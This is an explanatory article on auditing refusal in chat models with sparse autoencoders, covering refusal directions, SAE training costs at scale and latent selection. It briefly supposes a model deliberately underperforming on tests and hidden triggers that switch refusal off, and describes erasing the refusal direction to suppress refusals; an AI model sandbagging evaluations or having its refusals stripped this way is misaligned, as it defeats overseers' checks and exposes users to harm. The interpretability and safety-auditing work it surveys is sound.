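# Auditing refusal in language models with sparse autoencoder features, and the limits of scale

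## What a feature-level audit of refusal is

Chat models decline some requests. For example, they usually refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Developers mostly check this behaviour by sending the model a large set of requests and counting the refusals. In a feature-level audit of refusal, the auditor instead splits the model's internal activity into thousands of components, searches for the ones that make the model refuse, and bases the conclusions on those components and their measured effects.

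A feature-level audit of refusal usually uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a few active components out of a large set. Researchers have mostly tried such audits on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The main open question is whether the audits still work on models many times larger.

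Auditors examine a model's internals because tests of its outputs can miss some of its behaviour. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by nearly thirty researchers who study how neural networks compute their outputs, argue that no finite set of tests can fully capture a model's behaviour, because some of it may appear only in circumstances that nobody foresaw. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which would make the result unreliable.

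### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has one running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update at layer $l$ in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

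$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The attention block $h_{\text{attn}}$ brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block $h_{\text{ffn}}$ transforms each token's vector on its own. Both blocks only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer is the sum of all earlier contributions. A researcher can therefore subtract one contribution, run the rest of the model, and see how the output changes.

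Most of the numbers in these vectors don't have a single meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron (one unit inside a layer) in a small model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. Anthropic's *Toy models of superposition* demonstrated this in small networks trained on synthetic data. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it has a great many more that are nearly at right angles, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once. When Sharkey and colleagues wrote, it was still unsettled whether superposition is a true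 account of large models or only a useful picture.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions in the activation space, and only a few are active at a time, then one can try to recover them by looking for a long list of directions from which every activation can be rebuilt with a short sum. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a particularly simple version. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of strengths $c$, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

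$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Each row $f_i$ of the matrix $M$ is one direction, $b$ is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One direction together with its strength is a latent, and the full set of latents is the dictionary. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$, while the language model itself stays frozen, so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

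The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths, which penalises using many latents, and $\alpha$ sets their balance. Cunningham and colleagues also fix every direction at length one, because the network could otherwise shrink the penalty by making its directions longer and its strengths smaller.

A toy example shows how training trades accuracy for sparsity. Take a residual stream of two numbers and a dictionary of three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation to rebuild is (4, 3.5), and its dot products with the three directions are 4, 3.5 and 5.3. Adding offsets of −4, −4 and 0 and then applying ReLU gives strengths of 0, 0 and 5.3, so only the last latent is active. The decoder returns 5.3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.24, 3.18), which leaves errors of −0.24 and 0.32. The squared error is 0.16, the sparsity penalty at $\alpha$ = 0.1 is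 0.53, and the loss is 0.69. Strengths of 4 and 3.5 on the other two latents would have rebuilt the activation perfectly, but with a loss of 0.75. Training therefore favours the one-latent description despite its error.

That leftover of (−0.24, 0.32) is the reconstruction error. To ablate the active latent in an audit, a researcher changes its strength from 5.3 to zero. If the researcher then adds this error back, as some studies do, the rest of the model still computes with a vector that no latent describes.

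The method finds readable latents in real models. One latent in the study by Cunningham and colleagues was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it made the model less inclined to predict an "s" next, as one would expect from words like "let's". By an automated readability score, their latents beat individual neurons and several standard decompositions, although the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. The models had only 70 and 410 million parameters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model.

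The literature often calls latents "features", but the two words have different meanings here. A feature is a concept that the language model supposedly represents, and a latent is whatever the SAE learned. An auditor has to show that the latent matches the feature.

### Refusal and the refusal direction

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) notes that developers usually train models to refuse with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). In RLHF, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. DPO trains on such comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods change most of the model's parameters rather than adding an explicit rule, so even the developer does not know in advance which parts of the network produce refusals.

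A model can make two kinds of refusal error. It can answer a harmful request or decline a harmless one. An audit has to test both kinds of request, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests alone. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested for both errors in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They sorted requests into four pools (harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, harmless and answered), drew 50 from each, and measured how an intervention changed the refusal rate on harmful and harmless requests.

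Most later work starts from a result by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average residual stream over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones, which gave a single direction. Erasing that direction from the stream suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the finding might not hold at greater scale and that it was unclear what the direction means.

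Later work suggests that the single direction is better for controlling refusal than for describing it. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, which covered safety refusals but also requests with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet pushing the model along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together in much the same way, and only the style of the refusals differed. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, so something else was producing those refusals. With an SAE, the same team found a core of latents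 common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of specialised ones. They estimated each direction from only 32 requests per class, though they checked some of the directions on independent samples.

Other work supports this. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. This separation matters in practice because under some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal), the model still represents the request as harmful but answers anyway. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that 28–48% of the upstream components are enough to produce 88–101% of the effect of steering along a refusal direction. That is still a lot for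 an auditor to read, although the paper calls it sparse.

### Four conclusions an audit might claim

Audits of refusal can end in claims of very different strength: that a refusal latent is present, that it causes refusal, that the list of causes is complete, or that some dangerous mechanism is absent.

Presence is the easiest to show. Joad and colleagues score a latent by the share of refused harmful requests on which it is active, minus the share of answered harmless requests on which it is active. A latent active on 90% of the refused harmful requests and 5% of the answered harmless ones would score 0.85. The score is a correlation, so a high-scoring latent might respond to violent vocabulary without influencing the answer. Sharkey and colleagues make the same point about linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, which can succeed on activations that have no causal link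 to the output. They also think correlations can be good enough for some purposes. For example, a deception alarm will still go off when a model deceives, even if it also goes off when the model only recognises deception.

An auditor has to intervene on a latent before claiming that it causes refusal. Ablating the latent tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and amplifying it tests whether it is sufficient. The results can differ because networks sometimes contain backup components that take over when another part is removed. An intervention can also push activations outside the range that occurs in normal use, where odd behaviour proves little. Comparison with random latents helps. Joad and colleagues ran such controls, but they describe their interventions on refusal directions as tests of relevance and do not claim causal mediation.

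Researchers who trace circuits, the subnetworks behind particular behaviours, commonly judge their results on three properties defined by Sharkey and colleagues: faithfulness (the parts found reproduce the behaviour of the whole), minimality (none of them is superfluous) and completeness (nothing outside them matters). An audit of refusal is complete only if nothing the auditor left off the list matters. The refusals that survived the removal of the safety direction show that a search starting from one kind of request can miss the causes of refusal for another. Averages can also hide gaps, since Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit may approximate a model well on average over a set of inputs but badly on individual ones.

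Ideally, a safety case would show that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism, such as a hidden trigger that switches refusal off. This is harder than showing that a mechanism exists, which can take only one good example, because it is a claim about the whole model. Sharkey and colleagues discuss this as "enumerative safety", the idea of listing all of a network's components and recognising that none of them produces the dangerous behaviour. They think weak versions, about specific behaviours, might be feasible with near-term methods, but that strong versions need substantial progress in both finding and describing components. SAEs add a further difficulty because a dictionary can lack the relevant latent. The review cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted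 text did. An auditor with the wrong dictionary could therefore search all of it and find no refusal mechanism, even though the model regularly refuses requests.

### The steps of an audit

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. Applied to refusal and carried through to a usable result, that becomes six steps:

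1. Get a dictionary, by training an SAE on the model or by finding a public one.
2. Shortlist the latents that might matter for refusal, and label them, usually by reading the texts on which they are most active.
3. Test the candidates by ablating or amplifying them and measuring refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.
4. Check the result: whether it reappears with a retrained SAE and fresh requests, and what the list leaves unexplained.
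5. Extend it to other models.
6. Compare it with cheaper methods, such as a linear probe, the refusal direction, or plain testing from outside.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, cover much of this list on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took public SAEs, kept the latents closest in direction to the refusal direction, and ranked those by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of what ablating each latent would do. They then changed the strengths of the top-ranked latents, used a classifier to judge the answers, and checked whether the models' general language and reasoning abilities had declined. The latents fell into two groups, one for harm and one for refusal, and the harm latents acted on the refusal latents. In the main comparison they tested the latents on the same requests they had used to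 choose them, so the results measure how well the search works but are weak evidence about new requests. They also treat the refusal direction as an upper bound on how well a set of latents can control refusal. If that is right, the main reason to use latents has to be what they help explain, since the direction takes less compute and controls refusal at least as well.

Sharkey and colleagues would judge audits by that comparison. They consider looking for unsafe cognition a natural strength of interpretability, because few other fields try to understand what happens inside a model. In January 2025, they thought useful internal evaluations were probably already feasible. But they complain that researchers have often left out baselines that don't use interpretability and have too readily treated hypotheses as conclusions.

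### Three questions of scale

Model size is the obvious difficulty. Each SAE covers one place in the network, so a full decomposition needs at least one per layer, and each SAE typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. Sharkey and colleagues could not say whether the resources required grow faster or slower than model size, partly because nobody had publicly tried to decompose a whole model. Quality is also a problem. In an experiment the review cites, Gao and colleagues passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million latents, and its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

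An exact test of one latent on one request takes one run of the model, so testing a dictionary of 16,000 latents on 100 requests would take 1.6 million runs for one layer. Attribution scores every latent at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass per request, or 300 passes in total. But it relies on a linear approximation of effects that may not be linear, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the approximation is good enough. How much an auditor has to search depends on the conclusion, since a few latents may be enough for a claim about cause, but a claim of absence requires searching all of them.

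Transfer across model sizes and families involves two problems. Sharkey and colleagues ask whether a method developed on one kind of network works on another, and whether the conclusions carry over. An SAE-based method can fail to transfer simply because no SAE is available for the new model. Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions for three models, but had to leave Qwen-7B-Chat out of the latent analysis because they found no public SAE for it. Whether conclusions carry over depends on the "universality hypothesis", the conjecture that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Sharkey and colleagues consider this an open question because the field had concentrated on a few model families and had rarely compared results between them.

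## What it costs to train a dictionary, and which models have one

An audit with sparse autoencoders requires a dictionary for the model being audited. Auditors who don't train their own, as Yeo and colleagues and Joad and colleagues did not, can work only on models with a public dictionary.

### The largest models with dictionaries

Google's Gemma 3 family, five open models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, has the most complete public collection of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of all five models, at three places in each layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the residual stream after both. Each layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. At four depths in each model, the residual stream also has a dictionary of about a million latents. The collection also includes transcoders, which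 resemble SAEs but learn to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. There are separate versions for the base models, which have only learned to continue text, and for the chat models. Google DeepMind (2025), in its announcement *Gemma Scope 2*, reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the five models have together.

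*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs for seven of Alibaba's open models. Five are dense models, which use all their weights on every token, and the largest of these has 27 billion parameters. The other two, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward blocks. Each has only about 3 billion active parameters, the weights used for one token. The SAEs cover the residual stream at every layer of all seven models. They keep only the strongest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, which gives them an L0 (the average number of latents active on a token) of 50 or 100.

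Public dictionaries for still larger models are rare, and each covers a single layer. In January 2025 Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, released one for layer 50 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta. The file in Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* takes up 4.3 gigabytes, which implies about 65,000 latents at four bytes per parameter. A few months later, Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The name of the repository, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, suggests that both cover layer 37. Few independent researchers can run R1, so Goodfire also published the texts on which each latent is most active. An auditor can use those texts to label latents, but can't ablate them without running the model.

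The largest model on record as having an SAE is Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes training an SAE on one of its layers, but Goodfire's public list of models in June 2026 did not include that SAE. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts dictionaries, has a page titled *gpt-oss-20b* that offers SAEs with about 131,000 latents for the smaller of OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. The larger one, with 120 billion parameters, seems to have none. In June 2026 Neuronpedia's catalogue also listed an SAE for Olmo 3 32B, an open model slightly larger than the biggest Gemma.

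The widest dictionaries are older. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, and Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Each was trained on activations from one place in the network. Both models were closed, so outsiders couldn't repeat the work.

### Parameters, bytes and operations

Qwen3.5-27B is a convenient example, because the Qwen team published the dimensions of its dictionaries and trained one for every layer. The model's hidden size, the length of its residual stream vector, is 5,120. It has 64 layers, and each dictionary has 16 latents per dimension, which makes 81,920. The early SAE of Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both encoding and decoding, but most newer ones have two separate matrices. Leaving out the offsets, which are negligible, the number of parameters per layer is

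$$2 \times 5{,}120 \times 81{,}920 \approx 0.84 \text{ billion.}$$

For 64 layers that comes to 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model itself has.

Alibaba Cloud gives the size of the training data as 0.5 billion tokens. At two bytes per number, one activation vector takes 10,240 bytes, so the activations of one layer fill 5.1 terabytes and those of all layers 328 terabytes. A team can avoid storing them by feeding each activation to the SAE as soon as the model has produced it, but then it has to run the model again whenever it wants to try another width or level of sparsity.

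A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) per parameter per token, two to compute the output and four to compute the corrections. One layer's SAE therefore needs about 6 × 0.84 billion × 0.5 billion = 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and the SAEs for all 64 layers need 1.6 × 10²⁰. Running the language model over the same text to produce the activations takes only two FLOPs per parameter per token, or 2.7 × 10¹⁹ in total. A single graphics processor (GPU) that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second would finish both jobs in five and a half days.

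The table repeats the calculation for two larger dense models from Meta, with the same 16 latents per dimension and 0.5 billion tokens. Only the dictionaries in the Qwen column exist.

| | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | 5,120 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Layers | 64 | 80 | 126 |
| Latents per layer | 81,920 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| SAE parameters, one layer | 0.84 billion | 2.1 billion | 8.6 billion |
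| SAE parameters, all layers | 54 billion | 172 billion | 1,080 billion |
| Compared with the model | 2.0 times | 2.4 times | 2.7 times |
| Activations, one layer | 5.1 TB | 8.2 TB | 16.4 TB |
| Activations, all layers | 328 TB | 655 TB | 2,064 TB |
| FLOPs to train all SAEs | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 5.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10²¹ |
| FLOPs to run the model | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ |

The full set of SAEs stays at two to three times the size of the model, and there is a simple reason for this. Write $d$ for the hidden size and $r$ for the number of latents per dimension. An SAE has $2rd^2$ parameters, while one layer of a dense transformer has roughly $12d^2$ to $16d^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

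$$\frac{2rd^2}{12d^2 \text{ to } 16d^2} = \frac{r}{6} \text{ to } \frac{r}{8},$$

which contains neither the hidden size nor the number of layers. At $r = 16$ the result lies between 2 and 2.7 for a dense model of any size. So as long as the ratio of width to hidden size and the number of tokens stay fixed, the cost of a full set grows in step with the model and no faster.

A developer needs little extra computation to train a full set of SAEs. Pretraining a model on ten trillion tokens takes several thousand times as much computation as training the SAEs on 0.5 billion. Outsiders have a harder time because they have to run the model and move the data.

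Goodfire collected the activations of one layer of Kimi K2 on 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second this would have taken about a year, so its engineers modified an inference server, the software that runs large models efficiently for many users, to copy activations to disk without slowing the model down much. Ten machines with eight GPUs each then did the job in six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, and the compressed activations filled 33 terabytes. Kimi K2 has about 32 billion active parameters, so at the speed assumed above the job would have taken only about 130 GPU-hours, and the estimates in the table are probably too low by a similar factor. The estimates also assume few tokens. Goodfire thinks that tens of millions are enough for small models but that a model as large as Kimi K2 needs billions, because it encodes more concepts and finer distinctions.

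### How much data a dictionary needs

Reusing activations during training reduces the storage needed. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured how far activations can be reused. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with four widths from 16,000 to 128,000 latents and three training budgets of up to 1.28 billion tokens. Within each budget they varied the number of distinct activations, from using every activation once to repeating a small stored set 128 times. They judged the SAEs by explained variance, the share of the variation in new activations that the SAE reconstructs.

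Explained variance rose quickly as the number of stored activations grew, then levelled off. At the largest budget, the narrowest dictionary came within half a percentage point of its best result with 20 million distinct activations, which cut storage by a factor of 64, from 10.5 terabytes to 0.16. The widest needed 160 million, which cut storage by a factor of 8. Explained variance also levelled off in two other layers, in three Qwen models, with two other types of SAE, and with mathematical text and Python code.

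Koriagin and colleagues summarise the trade-off in two formulas. A set of $U$ distinct activations, each repeated $R$ times after the first pass, is worth as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

fresh ones. $R^*$ sets how soon repetition stops helping. By their fitted values, it falls from about 24 repeats for the narrowest dictionary to about 8 for the widest. Explained variance then follows

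$$EV = E_\infty - A D^{-\alpha} - B N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta},$$

where $D$ is the width and $E_\infty$ the ceiling. The middle term is the loss from having too few latents, and the last term is the loss from having too little data. The fitted $\alpha$ is 0.486, so halving the loss from limited width takes about four times as many latents.

At the largest budget, the number of distinct activations needed was roughly proportional to SAE width, at about 1,200 per latent. If that held for Qwen3.5-27B, each layer would need about 100 million activations, which would take up 1 terabyte, compared with 5.1 for the full data. This is a long extrapolation. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, each setting had one training run, and the SAEs were sparser than Qwen-Scope's. Even if it holds, replay reduces the storage needed but does little to slow its growth with model size. With a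 fixed number of latents per dimension, a model with twice the hidden size needs twice as many activations, each twice as long, so storage per layer quadruples, as does the number of SAE parameters.

Explained variance is also an average, so losing a rare feature would hardly change it, even though an auditor of refusal may care about that feature. Koriagin and colleagues point out that replay can't introduce a feature that is absent from the stored set. If tokens were independent, a feature that occurs with probability $p$ would be missing from a set of $U$ tokens with probability $(1-p)^U$. A feature that occurs on one token in ten million would appear twice on average in a set of 20 million tokens, but would have about a 14% chance of not appearing at all. It would appear about 128 times in the full 1.28 billion tokens. The study also checked its dictionaries with several other tests,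 including automated interpretability and sparse probing, and found no sharp drop at the recommended sizes, but it did not test for refusal latents.

### Dictionaries that span several layers

If each layer has its own SAE, even a good SAE captures only part of a feature that the model spreads over several layers. A feature that persists through the network also reappears as a separate latent at every layer. Cross-layer transcoders address these problems with latents that each read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one.

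A cross-layer transcoder needs many more parameters than separate transcoders because each latent has a decoder direction for its own layer and every later one. For a model with $L$ layers, that takes $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, while separate transcoders need only $L$. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers, so it would need 2,080 decoders instead of 64. At 81,920 latents per layer, the cross-layer transcoder would have about 900 billion parameters, or 33 times as many as the model.

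McDougall and colleagues report that computation also grows with the square of the depth in a naive implementation. They reduced this to roughly linear growth with code that skips latents that are zero. The parameters still have to be stored, so the team split them across many devices.

Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. The paper doesn't give a reason, but the obvious explanation is the expense of training them for larger models. The 1B model has 26 layers and a hidden size of 1,152, while the 27B model has 62 layers and a hidden size of 5,376. With the same number of latents per layer, the 27B model's decoders would be about 26 times as large. If the number of latents per layer also grew in proportion to the hidden size, they would be about 120 times as large.

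All five models have a crosscoder, an alternative that takes less compute to train. It applies the same idea to the activations of only four layers, spaced from 25% to 85% of the way through the model. McDougall and colleagues start training from the finished single-layer SAEs, leaving out latents that closely match one already taken from an earlier layer.

In a comparison on the 1B model, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for a given share of the influence on the output. An auditor of a 27B model has no cross-layer transcoder and will probably have to read more latents, including more duplicates.

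### How wide is wide enough?

Every figure in the table is based on 16 latents per dimension. That ratio is a convention, and there is no strong reason to think that the number of features in a model is proportional to its hidden size. For example, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same hidden size as Qwen3-1.7B, so both get dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, although the first has almost 18 times as many parameters. The Qwen team evidently saw this as a limitation, because it also trained dictionaries with 64 latents per dimension for its two mixture-of-experts models, to capture finer detail. The problem is even clearer with Kimi K2. Its hidden size is only 7,168, so a full set of SAEs at the usual ratio would have about 100 billion parameters, a tenth of the model. Training them would take comparatively little compute, but it is doubtful that they could cover what a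 trillion-parameter model represents.

Other teams have trained wider dictionaries. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B has only 8 latents per dimension, but Gemma Scope 2 has 49 per dimension at every layer of the 27B model and 195 at four of those layers. McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries reconstructed the 1B model's activations better, but width had no significant effect on the latents' automated interpretability scores.

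Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested whether a wider dictionary helps with an actual intervention. They taught four small models facts about invented authors, trained SAEs with 4,000 to 64,000 latents on every layer, and then turned down the latents most specific to one author. They measured selectivity, the damage to the model's knowledge of that author divided by the damage to its knowledge of the others. In GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), average selectivity rose from 1.1 with the narrowest dictionaries to 5.5 with the widest. In GPT-2 Small (117 million), it fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0.

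In Llama 3.2 1B, the largest of the four models, selectivity was 4.6 at the usual ratio of 16 latents per dimension and 6.1 at 32, so dictionaries at the usual ratio were too narrow to give the best result. Forgetting an author is a different task from refusing a request, and results from models with a billion parameters or fewer are weak evidence about a model with 70 billion. But if anything, the trend suggests that larger models need higher ratios, in which case the cost of a full set of dictionaries would grow faster than the model.

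Training dictionaries would soon become prohibitively expensive as they grew wider and covered more layers. A dictionary as wide as the one for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, would have 172 billion parameters on a single layer of Qwen3.5-27B. Dictionaries of that width on all 64 layers would have 11 trillion parameters in total, about 400 times as many as the model. An auditor with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between narrow dictionaries at every layer and a very wide one at a single layer, and the wide one requires knowing in advance which layer matters for refusal.

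A wider SAE may also waste some of its extra latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats SAE training as a problem of allocating latents to features. If every feature were simply present or absent, one latent would be enough for each, and a wider SAE would keep adding features from most to least common. But some features, which the paper calls feature manifolds, have a continuous range of values, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can divide a circle among 4, 8 or 24 latents, and in the paper's toy experiment the loss kept falling slightly as each latent's arc got shorter. Training may therefore add another latent to a common circle instead of capturing a rare feature that has no latent yet.

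Which of these happens depends on two rates. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. (These exponents are unrelated to the ones in the law for training data.) If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

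$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only 5.4 times as many features. In a much worse simulated case, the most common feature was a manifold, all the others were simple, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, since nobody has measured either rate in a language model. They also found some evidence against it. SAEs stopped subdividing a toy manifold early when its points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction. Their model also assumes that features lie at right angles and that each latent serves only one feature, which they acknowledge is not true in practice.

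In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. On the attention outputs of the 1.7B model, SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently than SAEs with 16,000 at the same L0. The researchers suspect that the wider dictionaries had split stable latents into finer, less consistent ones.

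An auditor therefore can't assume that a million latents represent a million concepts. Claims that a model lacks a particular feature are the least reliable, because a dictionary is most likely to miss rare features, and a hidden trigger would be rare by design.

### Chat text or web text

The choice of training text can matter as much as width. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) give the clearest evidence in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chat model with half a billion parameters. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and the same settings, and each used 400 million tokens of training text. They trained one on the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with chatbots.

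The two SAEs weren't far apart on ordinary measures. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the web SAE 75%. Kissane and colleagues then computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and tested how many latents each SAE needed to rebuild it. One latent from the chat SAE rebuilt it better than 32 from the web SAE. The most relevant latents in the chat SAE were active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. The closest match in the web SAE responded to mentions of harmful things, such as the word "bomb", anywhere in the request. An auditor could not have predicted this difference from the explained variance.

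The likely reason is again frequency. Web text contains plenty of violence but few requests to a chatbot, and an SAE with 32,768 latents gains little from using one for something that rarely appears in its training data. If so, a wider dictionary might recover the missing latent, but training on more relevant text takes less compute. Even an SAE trained on only the users' side of the conversations, about 100 million tokens, rebuilt the refusal direction better than the web SAE did. The experiment covered one small model, with one training run per dataset and an older type of SAE.

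He and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 5 to 9 billion tokens of educational web pages, with no chat text, and the dictionaries still contained latents that raised refusal when amplified. In Qwen3-4B, amplifying one of these latents increased refusals on a standard test from 69% to 95% for unsafe requests and from 3% to 52% for safe ones, so this latent may well be as coarse as the one in the Pile SAE. The far larger amount of training text might also explain why the dictionary contained the Qwen3-4B latent.

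This matters for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest dense model in Qwen-Scope. It is the only one of the seven models for which the team used the chat version, but the team still trained its dictionary on text from Alibaba's pretraining data. That text may include more conversations than the Pile does, and the dictionary is more than twice as wide as those of Kissane and colleagues. Still, an auditor should check that the dictionary can rebuild the refusal direction from a few latents before concluding anything from a failed search. Auditors should be even more cautious with Goodfire's SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which were trained only on reasoning and mathematics. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B looks more suitable because it builds on the company's earlier work with LMSYS-Chat-1M.

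### Reusing a base model's dictionary

For the other six Qwen models, an auditor of the chat version would have to use the base model's dictionary. Kissane and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on a small Qwen model. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat text rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so in this case the text mattered more than the model version. The result is encouraging for using base dictionaries on chat models in general, but not for Qwen-Scope, whose base dictionaries were trained on pretraining text.

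For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from each base model's finished dictionary and continued training it on conversations with the chat model. The users' prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another public collection, and the Gemma models wrote the answers, so the training data included any refusals they gave. Starting from a finished dictionary shortens training and keeps most latents matched between the base and chat dictionaries, so an auditor can check which ones chat training changed.

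Google DeepMind intends these chat dictionaries for studying refusal mechanisms, among other uses. But the paper's evaluations mostly use pretraining text and don't show whether the extra training added refusal latents that the base dictionary lacked. The test that Kissane and colleagues used would settle this for each Gemma model with only a few dozen pairs of requests.

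## Choosing and labelling candidate latents

Even a small model has too many latents to test one by one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 latents in a set of public dictionaries with only about 16,000 on each of 26 layers. An auditor therefore needs a quick way to choose the few dozen or few hundred worth testing properly. The usual options are to compare each latent's direction with the refusal direction, to compare its activity on harmful and harmless requests, or to use gradients to estimate its effect on the answer.

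### Similarity to the refusal direction

An auditor who already has the refusal direction can compute its cosine similarity with every latent's direction and keep the closest matches. This takes almost no computation, because the model doesn't have to run again.

Even the latents closest to the refusal direction are far from parallel to it. The refusal latents that Yeo and colleagues found had a cosine similarity of 0.23 with it, and their harm latents 0.19. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these matches are not due to chance. But they are weak enough that the refusal direction evidently combines many latents.

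This method finds latents that write refusal into the residual stream, but it can miss latents that trigger refusal indirectly. A latent for weapons may point in a different direction and still cause a refusal, because later layers respond to it. The resulting list also depends on the layer that supplied the refusal direction. When Yeo and colleagues took the latents most similar to that direction from the whole model, the list worked on Llama-3.1-8B but failed on Gemma-2-2B, probably because the selection was biased towards latents near that layer.

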